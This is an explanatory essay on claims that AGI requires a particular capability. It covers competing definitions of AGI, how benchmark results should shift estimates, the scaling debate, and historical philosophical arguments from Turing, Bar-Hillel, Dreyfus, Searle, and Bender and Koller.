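# Claims that AGI needs a particular capability first, and how they are tested

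## What a milestone claim says and what would test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Since the early days of computing, people have disagreed about whether anyone can build one, and how soon. Sceptics have often named one thing that machines cannot do and concluded that AGI must wait for it. At various times that thing has been chess, common sense, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, an internal model of how the world works, learning on the job, or original discovery. A milestone claim is a claim that ties the arrival of AGI to one named capability or test.

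ARC Prize, which runs a contest for AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, made a milestone claim when it launched the contest. It noted that AI systems could already beat people at poker, chess and Go, but that nobody could simply retrain a system made for one game to play another. Researchers had to design and build a new system each time. ARC Prize called this a failure to generalize, and concluded that without the ability to generalize, AI would "forever be rate-limited" by the human intelligence in the loop.

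The argument combines a claim about what general intelligence requires, a claim about what the systems of the day could do, and a claim about the future. These need different kinds of evidence. Anyone testing them must first define AGI, because some definitions already include the milestone capability.

### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, a system qualifies by the work it can do, regardless of how it acquired its skill or how much data its developers used. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, point out that definitions of this type leave open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

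François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles used in the contest, starts from the opposite end. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he treated skill as merely the output of intelligence. Intelligence itself he defined as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it has into new skills, over some range of tasks. The measure takes account of the system's priors (what it brought to the task), its experience (how much it had to take in about the task) and the generalization difficulty (roughly, how far the task lies from anything it has met). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea as a ratio, which in rough form is:

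intelligence ≈ speed of acquiring new skills ÷ (experience, prior knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them)

So two programs that play a game equally well can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed fifty practice games and the other fifty million. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* justifies this measure on the grounds that a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalizes by itself. For the same reason, ARC Prize rejects the "economically valuable work" definition as a measure of intelligence, though it grants that a system meeting that definition is a useful goal.

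If general intelligence is measured as a ratio, there is no natural point at which it begins. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* therefore treats it as a matter of degree, so anyone who talks about AGI arriving has to add a threshold. ARC Prize sets the threshold at the human level, defining AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

A system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI and fail Chollet's, or the reverse. Suppose a company trains a system at great expense on nearly every kind of office, laboratory and legal work, then freezes it so that it can't learn anything more. If it outperforms people at most of that work on its own, it may well be AGI by OpenAI's charter, but it could fall far short of Chollet's standard. Now suppose another system picks up new skills from a handful of examples, but nobody has yet trained it for any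 job. It meets Chollet's standard and fails OpenAI's. "AGI needs efficient learning" is therefore true by definition for anyone who adopts Chollet's standard, and no experiment could count against it. For someone who adopts OpenAI's, it is a conjecture about how much of the economy a system could take over without learning efficiently, and it could turn out false.

One can argue that Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency captures what people meant by the word all along. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, reasonably doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to this efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that the efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. This weaker claim makes efficient learning good evidence of intelligence without making it a requirement for AGI.

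The importance of choosing a definition became clear in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's own documents no longer settle what AGI means. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, kept AGI in the mission statement without defining it.

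In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged the claim under several families of definition, using the same evidence from 2024 and 2025 each time. He could certify it under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on levels of capability, psychometric profiles or skill acquisition. He reached no verdict under the economic definition because he lacked evidence that the systems had replaced labour. He acknowledges that he chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so the exercise is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

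### Necessary, sufficient, or only a sign

People who name a milestone rarely say how it relates to AGI. A *necessary milestone* is a capability that every AGI must have, though a system that has it may still fall far short of AGI. A *sufficient milestone* is a capability that only an AGI could have, so reaching it would show that AGI had arrived, but failing to reach it would not rule AGI out. A *sign of progress* is weaker than either and only makes it more likely that AGI is near.

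Confusing necessary conditions for AGI, sufficient conditions and signs of it leads to familiar mistakes. For example, some researchers have proposed a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize as a goal for AI. This cannot be necessary for matching people in general, since almost no one makes such a discovery. It might also not be sufficient, if a specialised system could do it in one area of chemistry. Someone who denies that a system is AGI because it hasn't made such a discovery is treating the milestone as necessary, and someone who announces AGI as soon as a system makes one is treating it as sufficient. It would be safer for both to call the discovery a sign of AGI.

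Chollet has been clearer than most about how the capability he names relates to AGI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what GPT-5, then unreleased, would have to do to convince him that it was on the path to AGI. Chollet wanted to see a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a task truly novel relative to its training data, and he said the same evidence would impress him for any AI technique. As he framed it there, such adaptation is a sign of progress. Because he committed to this standard in advance, it is harder to revise quietly after a model meets it.

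Milestone claims also differ in scope. Some authors hold that no machine can have the capability, while others hold only that a particular approach cannot deliver it. The approach most often in question today is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text and usually receives further training to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes the narrower claim. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that LLMs that generate text one piece at a time can never reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models (internal representations of how an environment works), sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. Although he calls LLMs a dead end, LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible. He has proposed a different architecture to supply what is missing, and in 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if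 not a decade", with a chance of much longer.

The claim that an approach cannot lead to AGI shows that AGI is distant only if no other approach will succeed soon. The argument also requires a fixed definition of the approach. Defenders of LLMs include the software that lets a model search for documents, call other programs and write out its reasoning, so a critic's claim about text prediction alone may be true but not apply to the systems that companies build.

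### The argument, premise by premise

With M standing for whatever capability the sceptic has named, the missing-capability argument runs:

- AGI needs M.
- Present systems lack M.
- M is far off, or out of reach altogether.
- So AGI is far off, or out of reach altogether.

The reasoning is valid, since AGI cannot arrive before M if it cannot exist without M. The conclusion follows from the first and third lines alone. Sceptics include "present systems lack M" because it is their main evidence that M is far off. On its own, it is weak evidence, because machines also lacked each of their current capabilities shortly before acquiring it.

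If "AGI needs capability M" is true by definition, nothing could count against it. If it is an empirical claim, only an AGI without M would refute it outright. Testing present systems for M can't do that, whatever the result. Weaker evidence against the claim comes when a system without M does a task that people thought required M, because this removes a reason to believe that AGI needs it. But a sceptic can always reply that the task was easier than it looked, and is often right.

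"Present systems lack M" is the premise that experiments can test. If a system passes a good test for M, the result undercuts both that premise and "M is far off", because M has already arrived. The sceptic should then either give up the argument or name a different capability and give a new argument that AGI needs it.

All this assumes that passing the test shows M, and much of the dispute about AI testing concerns that assumption. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures the ability it is named after. A reading-comprehension test has poor construct validity if people can choose the right answers without reading the passages, however hard the passages are. A separate fault, *contamination*, occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them, so that the model may recall an answer that a person would have to work out. Sarma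 and colleagues list both as known problems with AI benchmarks (standard tests on which developers compare models), along with spurious correlations that inflate scores and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. Developers who want a high score may train for the benchmark instead of the ability. Keeping the questions secret does not remove every difficulty. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's contest, concludes that the best models' reasoning still depended on how well their knowledge covered the subject, and that this creates new forms of contamination.

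Failures need the same scrutiny. A system may fail because it lacks M or because it is hindered by the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may do during a test. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test under one harness and 99.9% under another that preserved its reasoning between requests. Scoring rules can also change how progress appears. Sarma and colleagues cite research on abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly as models grew. When the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marking with a finer measure, many of the jumps became smooth improvement. Milestones are all-or-nothing by design, so a long run of failures followed by a surprising pass may conceal years of steady progress. Someone who saw only the failures would have had no grounds to conclude that M was far off.

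The last premise needs a different kind of evidence, namely rates of improvement, any proofs of impossibility, and expert judgement about what remains to be done.

### Getting a testable claim out of a philosophical one

Some milestone claims are worded so that no result could count against them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) offers a set of tools for such cases. It treats every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims of impossibility. Its example is the law of conservation of energy, which predicts that no perpetual motion machine will work. An argument that AI is impossible should likewise rule out something observable.

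Armstrong and colleagues' first tool is to extract the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim. They apply it to J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that Gödel sentences make AI impossible. For any formal system containing arithmetic, one can construct a sentence equivalent to "there is no proof of this sentence in the system". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove that sentence, but Lucas thought people can see that it is true. His argument puts no limit on what an intelligent machine might do, so it is unclear what would test it. Armstrong and colleagues use the intuition behind it to make a weaker prediction that could be checked, which is that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs.

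Extracting a prediction from an argument usually narrows the claim. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of Bruce Edmonds, who used a family of mathematical results to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This still allows a program that does better than any human in every situation a human will ever meet, so the result hardly constrains the future, even though it seems at first to exclude AI. Armstrong and colleagues warn against the temptation to extract a weak version of an argument one dislikes and a strong version of one's own. They also accept that the person who made the argument may disown the extracted prediction.

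The other tool is to expose hidden assumptions. Lucas's argument contrasts a formal system with a human mathematician. But a formal system, in the sense the theorem needs, contains every consequence of its axioms at once. No program running on a real machine does, because programs have limited time and memory, as people do. So Lucas assumed that a working computer program resembles a logically omniscient agent more than it resembles a person. Armstrong and colleagues identify this assumption as one of the real sources of disagreement, without declaring it false, so the two sides can now argue about it. Their paper analyzes Hubert Dreyfus's early attack on AI and John Searle's Chinese room in the same way.

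The phrase "forever rate-limited" in ARC Prize's launch argument is too vague to test. A testable version might be that no system that is bad at learning unfamiliar games will complete a long research project without people steering it. This claim depends on the assumption that broad training cannot substitute for the ability to generalize. A developer might train a system on so many kinds of research problem that it rarely met an unfamiliar one, and the weakness would seldom show. Whether that is feasible depends on how varied research is, and ARC Prize and its critics could gather evidence on that.

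In the same paper, Armstrong and colleagues distinguish achievements that need grind, meaning hard work and resources that people are confident will suffice, from those that need insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. People can forecast grind quite well, and the paper's extreme example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth of computing power. But nobody knows how to forecast when a mathematician will have the insight needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics who say "M is far off" often argue that M awaits a conceptual breakthrough. If they are right, neither the optimist's date for AGI nor the sceptic's confidence that the breakthrough is decades away deserves much trust.

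### How far a pass should move an estimate

Most milestones are at best signs of progress, so it matters how strong a sign each one is. Bayes' theorem expresses that strength in terms of two pass rates. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and that if it is near, the best current system has a 90% chance of passing a certain test. A pass then has quite different meanings according to how often a system would pass in a world where AGI is still far away. If that rate is 60%, the chance that AGI is near after a pass is

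(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%.

If it is 5%, the same sum gives 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or about 82%.

| Chance of a pass if AGI is far off | Estimate that AGI is near, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | about 27% | about 6% |
| 5% | about 82% | about 3% |

In the top row, passing the test is no evidence of how near AGI is, because systems pass equally often whether AGI is near or far. The test may still be hard, and passing it may be a fine piece of engineering. But how informative a pass is about AGI depends on how rarely a system far from AGI could achieve it, not on how difficult the test is.

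People who disagree about what a pass means are therefore often disagreeing about that one rate, though they seldom state a figure for it. Faults in testing affect this rate more than any other. Poor construct validity and contamination both let systems pass without having the ability. Contamination can also worsen with time, so a test may begin near the bottom row and drift upward as copies of its questions spread across the internet and into training data. Earlier milestones help people estimate the rate. Each time a narrow system passes a test that people had reserved for general intelligence, they have reason to assume a higher rate for the next test of that kind.

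### Several milestones at once

Some forecasters list the capabilities they think AGI needs, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. If AGI needs five capabilities and each has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, multiplying gives 0.5⁵, or about a 3% chance that all five arrive by then. This estimate is correct only if the five are independent, meaning that learning one had arrived would not change the odds of the others. That is hard to believe for cognitive abilities, because one advance in training may produce several of them, and a shortage of money or computing power could delay them all.

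The sound way to estimate the chance of getting all five capabilities is to multiply conditional chances, starting with the chance of the first, then the chance of the second given that the first has arrived, and so on. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the other four has an 80% chance once its predecessors are in place, the joint chance is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%. That is nearly seven times the 3% obtained by treating the five as independent, each with a 50% chance. Without any information about how the five depend on one another, the 50% estimates are compatible with a joint chance anywhere from zero to 50%. Test results can overlap in the same way, so passing five tests of much the same ability is little more evidence than passing one.

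It is also wrong to assume that all the milestones will be reached at about the same time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, explains why this once seemed natural. If AI had climbed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met every definition of AGI at nearly the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose among them. Progress has instead been uneven, with systems far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others that look easier. Toner expects long gaps between when different definitions are met, and she now thinks that AGI is not a specific milestone at all. Even if it is one, reaching one milestone does not show that a system has reached the others. Success at mathematics, for instance, does not establish that a system can remember what it learned last week.

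### Whether scaling continues, and whether it is enough

The missing-capability argument now usually appears as a dispute about scaling, the practice of training similar models with ever more computing power and data. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Their review presents no new data, and language models drafted most of its prose under the researchers' direction and checking. But it separates the question of whether scaling will keep producing gains from the question of whether those gains, if they continue, will amount to general intelligence, which people tend to conflate.

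Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as computing power and data increase. The pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, so the record so far favours those who expect this trend to continue. The most definite worry is that data will run out. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2026 and 2032 developers will have used up the stock of high-quality public text written by people. Whether text generated by models can fully replace it is an open question.

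Further gains on benchmarks would not settle whether scaling is enough to reach AGI, since both sides expect scores to keep rising. Those who think it is enough point to how much models have learned across coding, medicine, mathematics and general knowledge, and expect tools and modest design improvements to supply the rest. Their opponents point to failures on problems unlike the training data and to unreliable reasoning over many steps, and infer that models lack something more scaling will not provide. A stronger version of this view holds that present architectures cannot invent their own successors, so the missing idea has to come from people. If so, rapid progress within the current approach would not bring AGI closer through automated research.

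According to Sarma and colleagues, people who believe scaling suffices tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it will need targeted innovations tend to expect it in the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who think deep learning will reach fundamental limits tend to expect it in the 2050s or later.

Sarma and colleagues look to training runs costing $10 billion or more to decide whether scaling suffices or an ingredient is missing. The case for scaling would be much stronger if models of that size robustly handled unfamiliar reasoning problems, causal inference and long chains of steps, whereas continued brittleness would strengthen the case for a missing ingredient. To interpret the result, researchers would need tests that can distinguish real generalization from very skilful interpolation between known examples, and Sarma and colleagues consider designing such tests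 an unsolved problem.

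## Philosophical arguments that machines lack something essential

The suspicion that machines lack something essential dates back to the first computers. Before anyone could build a system worth testing, philosophers and scientists argued for it from the nature of thought, language or skill. They usually started from an observation about how people do something and predicted, sometimes only implicitly, what machines would fail to do. Enough time has now passed to check several of those predictions.

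### Turing's list and Lovelace's objection

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) lists things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, making someone fall in love with it, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

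Turing remarked that people seldom gave any support for these claims, and he guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, nearly all of them built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He compared this reasoning to English children deciding that everybody speaks English. Many of the limits people had noticed came from small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. The monotonous behaviour of machines therefore reflected the hardware of the 1940s, and gave almost no support to the claim that the abilities they lacked were out of reach.

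Turing also rebutted some of the entries individually. He thought the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confuses two kinds of error. An abstract machine can't malfunction, by definition, but it can print a false sentence, and any machine that draws general conclusions from limited evidence will sometimes do so.

The claim that machines cannot do anything new goes back to Ada Lovelace. In an 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed, she wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing thought the evidence she had supported this view but did not rule out a machine that learns. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that did originate things.

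Another version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he rarely worked out in full what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind sees every consequence of a fact as soon as it learns it. He also expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little about what went on inside it, which makes it strange to insist that the machine does only what someone knew how to order it to do.

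Each entry on the list implies that no machine will ever do a particular thing, so a single success refutes it. Machines now learn from experience and make mistakes. They also make people fall in love with them. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical paper on whether LLMs have minds, mentions that some users fall in love with chatbots. The entries about feeling, such as enjoying strawberries, have no agreed test. Turing suspected that feeling lay behind many of the other entries too, because people who learn how a machine does something tend to find the method too mechanical to count.

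Whether a machine has done "something really new" is harder to settle. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching or come from applying well-known principles. Anyone who makes originality a milestone needs a standard that human discoveries would also meet.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation at MIT, gave a much more specific argument. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses a short story in which Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen," and the story ends with John very happy.

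A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. This information is not in the sentence, a dictionary or a grammar. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested that a word's meaning could be determined by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, who also use their knowledge of the world, and that Weaver had wrongly assumed it would work for computers.

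Bar-Hillel's colleagues proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel could imagine a machine making the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make the right ones at the right time.

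He also warned against extrapolating from early success. Even if a program cut the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, he expected the remaining ambiguities to take many times the effort already spent, and a few per cent to be impossible to resolve.

Bar-Hillel predicted that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, so a person would have to correct the output. This held for decades. He also made a stronger claim, that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" meant in the story, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example. Bar-Hillel (1962) later took a stronger view of translation as a whole, that unaided machines would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even on scientific texts.

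Farrell asked more recent systems to translate the pen sentence into Italian. GPT-4, a model from 2023, chose the word for a writing pen, while Google Translate and DeepL chose a word for an enclosure. Farrell does not conclude that the last two have a sense of size. He also points out that the sentence is ambiguous for people, since John might live on a farm and find his box in a sheep pen. One sentence is poor evidence either way, especially one that researchers have been quoting in print since 1960. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides three test sets for common sense in translation. *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2016) is a running collection of easy-looking sentences that systems got wrong. Davis was still updating it in 2023, for ChatGPT, but warned readers not to treat it as a serious benchmark.

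The premise of Bar-Hillel's argument that has held up worst is that somebody would have to write down an encyclopedia of facts and program a machine to look them up. Language models learn a good deal about boxes and pens by training on enormous amounts of text, without anyone listing the facts. This learning is uneven, as GPT-4's answer shows, but it is a way around the obstacle that Bar-Hillel considered beyond discussion.

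### Dreyfus on context and unformalised skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made Bar-Hillel's example part of a wider case against AI research. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation recruited Dreyfus, through his brother Stuart, to evaluate its AI programme, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) starts from the field's record. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1960 the chess program that he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. In every area Dreyfus examined except pattern recognition, researchers had succeeded quickly on simple tasks, made large claims and then stalled. They called each success a step towards the goal, but Dreyfus wrote that by that standard the first man to climb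 a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

Dreyfus thought the stalls occurred because people rely on abilities that no one could program. One is fringe consciousness, which is taking account of things without attending to them, as when a chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn. Another is telling what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. Dreyfus pointed out that Newell, Shaw and Simon's planning program only appeared to do this, because the programmers had sorted the operations into essential and inessential before it ran. The last is tolerating ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and the listener interprets it only as precisely as the occasion requires.

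Dreyfus argued that computers, unlike people, could handle only separate, explicit and unambiguous pieces of information. His example was betting on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past performance are usually enough to consider, but occasionally the result depends on something else, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish, but if it excluded unusual facts in advance, it would sometimes miss the decisive one.

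He then sorted intelligent activities by how far digital computers could go with them:

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error | open to programming |
| Non-formal | natural language, riddles, recognising varied and distorted patterns | wholly intractable |
| Simple formal | nim, checkers, reading a typed page | open to programming |
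| Complex formal | chess, Go, proofs in undecidable mathematics | open only to a small extent |

Another writer had asked for "milestones" for intelligent machines, and Dreyfus suggested in a footnote that the non-formal activities could serve as these. He held that significant progress there, and in the complex formal area, would require an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. His claim is therefore approach-relative, though the approach it excludes is the digital computer itself. In later books, including *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and *Mind over Machine* (1986), he developed the view that expertise depends mainly on informal and unconscious processes and very little on manipulating symbols.

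Armstrong and colleagues reviewed the 1965 report in 2014 and were impressed, particularly as Dreyfus had no background in AI. He had correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and was often "right for the right reasons", for example about the difficulty of ambiguity. However, he took the point too far. He suggested that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", but by 2014 digital computers were beating people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and translating most passages at least understandably. Dreyfus later maintained that he had never called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues reject this reading of the report.

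Readers of a blog version of the review, *AI prediction case study 2*, disagreed about how much credit Dreyfus deserves. One commenter called him a stopped clock. A critic who always says "never" may score well without having learned anything, just as a program that always outputs "A" scores 75% on a data set in which three quarters of the items belong to class A. The reply was that Dreyfus gave specific reasons, which turned out to be correct. This is fair for the programs of the 1960s, but it gives little help to anyone using his method to forecast what later programs would do.

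Turing had already identified the weak point in this argument. He considered the claim that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation. Rules for traffic lights, for example, might not cover red and green coming on together. Turing agreed that no such set of rules exists, but he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works. People may lack a complete set of rules and still obey laws, and the same can be true of a computer. A neural network does exact arithmetic underneath, but no programmer has given it exact rules for the meanings of words. Thousands of faint cues from the surrounding text can each shift its output slightly. It would be rash to call this fringe consciousness, but it does some of what Dreyfus thought only fringe consciousness could do.

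Brains are not digital, but that does not show that a task needs non-digital hardware. Turing's example was the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value the analyser would give for π, but it could choose at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

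### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 argument applies even if machines succeed at everything Dreyfus thought they would fail at. Searle imagines a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a person could. He knows no Chinese, but he sits in a locked room with the program's instructions written on paper. He receives strings of Chinese characters, follows the instructions and sends back other strings, which the people outside read as fluent replies. Searle understands none of the conversation, and nobody else is in the room. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, whether a person or a computer runs it.

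The usual objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the instructions, and so become the whole system, and still not understand a word. Neither side has persuaded many people on the other. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the argument's dependence on intuition. To accept the argument, one has to accept that the room preserves whatever matters about the program, that intuitions about the room are a reliable guide to algorithms, that the room only shuffles symbols, and that people do something more than that.

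Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, said in 1949 that he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until one wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this view leaves no way of knowing that anyone else thinks, and that by convention, people politely assume everyone does. He imagined questioning a machine about its sonnet. Asked why it had compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, it might say that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Told that Christmas is a winter's day, it might reply that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept answering this way an easy contrivance.

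Searle's argument puts no limit on how well a machine can perform, so it cannot show that AGI is far off under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI only by what a system can do. If a definition of AGI also requires understanding in Searle's sense, no behavioural test can show that AGI has arrived.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three testable predictions from the intuitions around the argument:

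- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who credit simple symbol-manipulating programs with understanding are mistaken, and their approach will not succeed.
- Other things being equal, a project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind in ordinary software.

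The programs of Searle's time used suggestive labels. SHRDLU, for instance, responded sensibly to "pick up a big red block" but could not handle those concepts outside its small world of blocks. Armstrong and colleagues judged the first two predictions correct because AI researchers had moved away from such programs, and thought it was too early to judge the third.

Searle should get little credit, because his argument applies equally to the approach that failed and to the neural networks that replaced it. The instructions in the room could just as well be a neural network's arithmetic, which he could carry out by hand with no more understanding than before. Today's leading language models run on conventional digital chips, which counts somewhat against the third prediction, though no one has compared the two kinds of project on equal terms.

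### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about language models. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

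The octopus handles small talk well. A then describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B's attempt to build one went. The octopus may get by with vague praise, because A will read meaning into it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here, since it can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

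The argument behind the story depends on two definitions. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A system trained on form alone observes only one side of that relation, so Bender and Koller concluded it cannot learn meaning. They left open what a system might learn if its training included more than form, such as pictures paired with descriptions.

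Unlike Searle, they offered examples of what would go wrong. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the message about the bear and the sticks, and it produced nothing useful. It also failed to complete "three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that any pure language model would fail too. That prediction proved wrong within months, when OpenAI described GPT-3. Although trained on text alone, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost without error if its prompt included a few worked examples. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, but that is weaker evidence because the web has plenty of such advice, the prompt has been public since 2020, and many current models learn from images and human ratings as well as text.

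Bender and Koller can still hold that GPT-3 adds without knowing what "five" means. That would put them in Searle's position, and they could no longer use a model's failure to grasp meaning to predict that it will fail at addition.

### From human means to necessary means

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, and Bender and Koller all argue from "people do this by means of X" to "nothing can do this without X". Searle argues similarly about understanding, which he reserves for things with the causal powers of a brain. The second statement does not follow from the first. For example, *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) lists what a good translation of a novel requires of the translator, including near-native command of the target language, some knowledge of the author's life, and imagination. The list describes a human translator well, but it does not show that no other process could produce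 an equally good book.

Dreyfus's own report includes cases where the step fails. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion without any attempt to imitate human thinking. Newell, Shaw and Simon built a theorem prover that used rules of thumb, as they believed people do, and it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. Hao Wang's program used no such rules and proved all 52 in under five minutes. Dreyfus could reply that checkers and logic are formal tasks, where he expected computers to do well. But he would then need to show that the step holds for informal tasks, and much of his argument was that nobody could see how else to do them. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, accused him of treating an inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to believe that no algorithm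 could.

Grzankowski and three colleagues, two of them at Google, which makes LLMs, examine the present-day version, in which critics point to how an LLM came to behave as it does. Some critics say that an LLM only predicts the next piece of text, so there is no need to suppose that it reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this objection works only if prediction and reasoning are competing explanations and prediction is the better one, and often they don't compete. A neurologist can explain someone's action by the firing of neurons without showing that the person had no beliefs. Similarly, predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic. A model might fail to learn logic from such exercises, but being trained on prediction doesn't show that it failed.

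They also doubt that the critic's explanation is always better. "It predicts the next word" fits any output, so it doesn't help predict what a model will be able to do. "It can keep track of what other people believe" does help, and an experimenter can check it. They accept, however, that the critics have a strong case about consciousness. An LLM is trained on countless descriptions of human experience, which may fully explain why it can produce one of its own. They conclude only that such arguments do not settle the matter, and that people may reasonably attribute undemanding states such as beliefs to LLMs in some cases.

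Other critics say that a system with the wrong history cannot have a given ability at all. On this view, fluent text can come from predicting words or from growing up among speakers and working out what they mean, but only the second history produces understanding. This assumes that the way humans come to understand is the only way possible, which needs its own support. Grzankowski and colleagues cite the term "Type-II anthropocentrism" for a related habit, in which someone sees a model match or beat the average person with a different strategy and takes the difference itself as evidence that the strategy is not general.

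### Success that hides a gap

The critics' best reply is that a different strategy may well be less general, which will show in unfamiliar cases. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should stop believing that the student understands arithmetic, because memorised answers or cheating now explain the good marks better. By the same reasoning, a machine with an ability should succeed across the tasks for which that ability is enough. If it fails on some of them, its successes on the others become weaker evidence that it has the ability.

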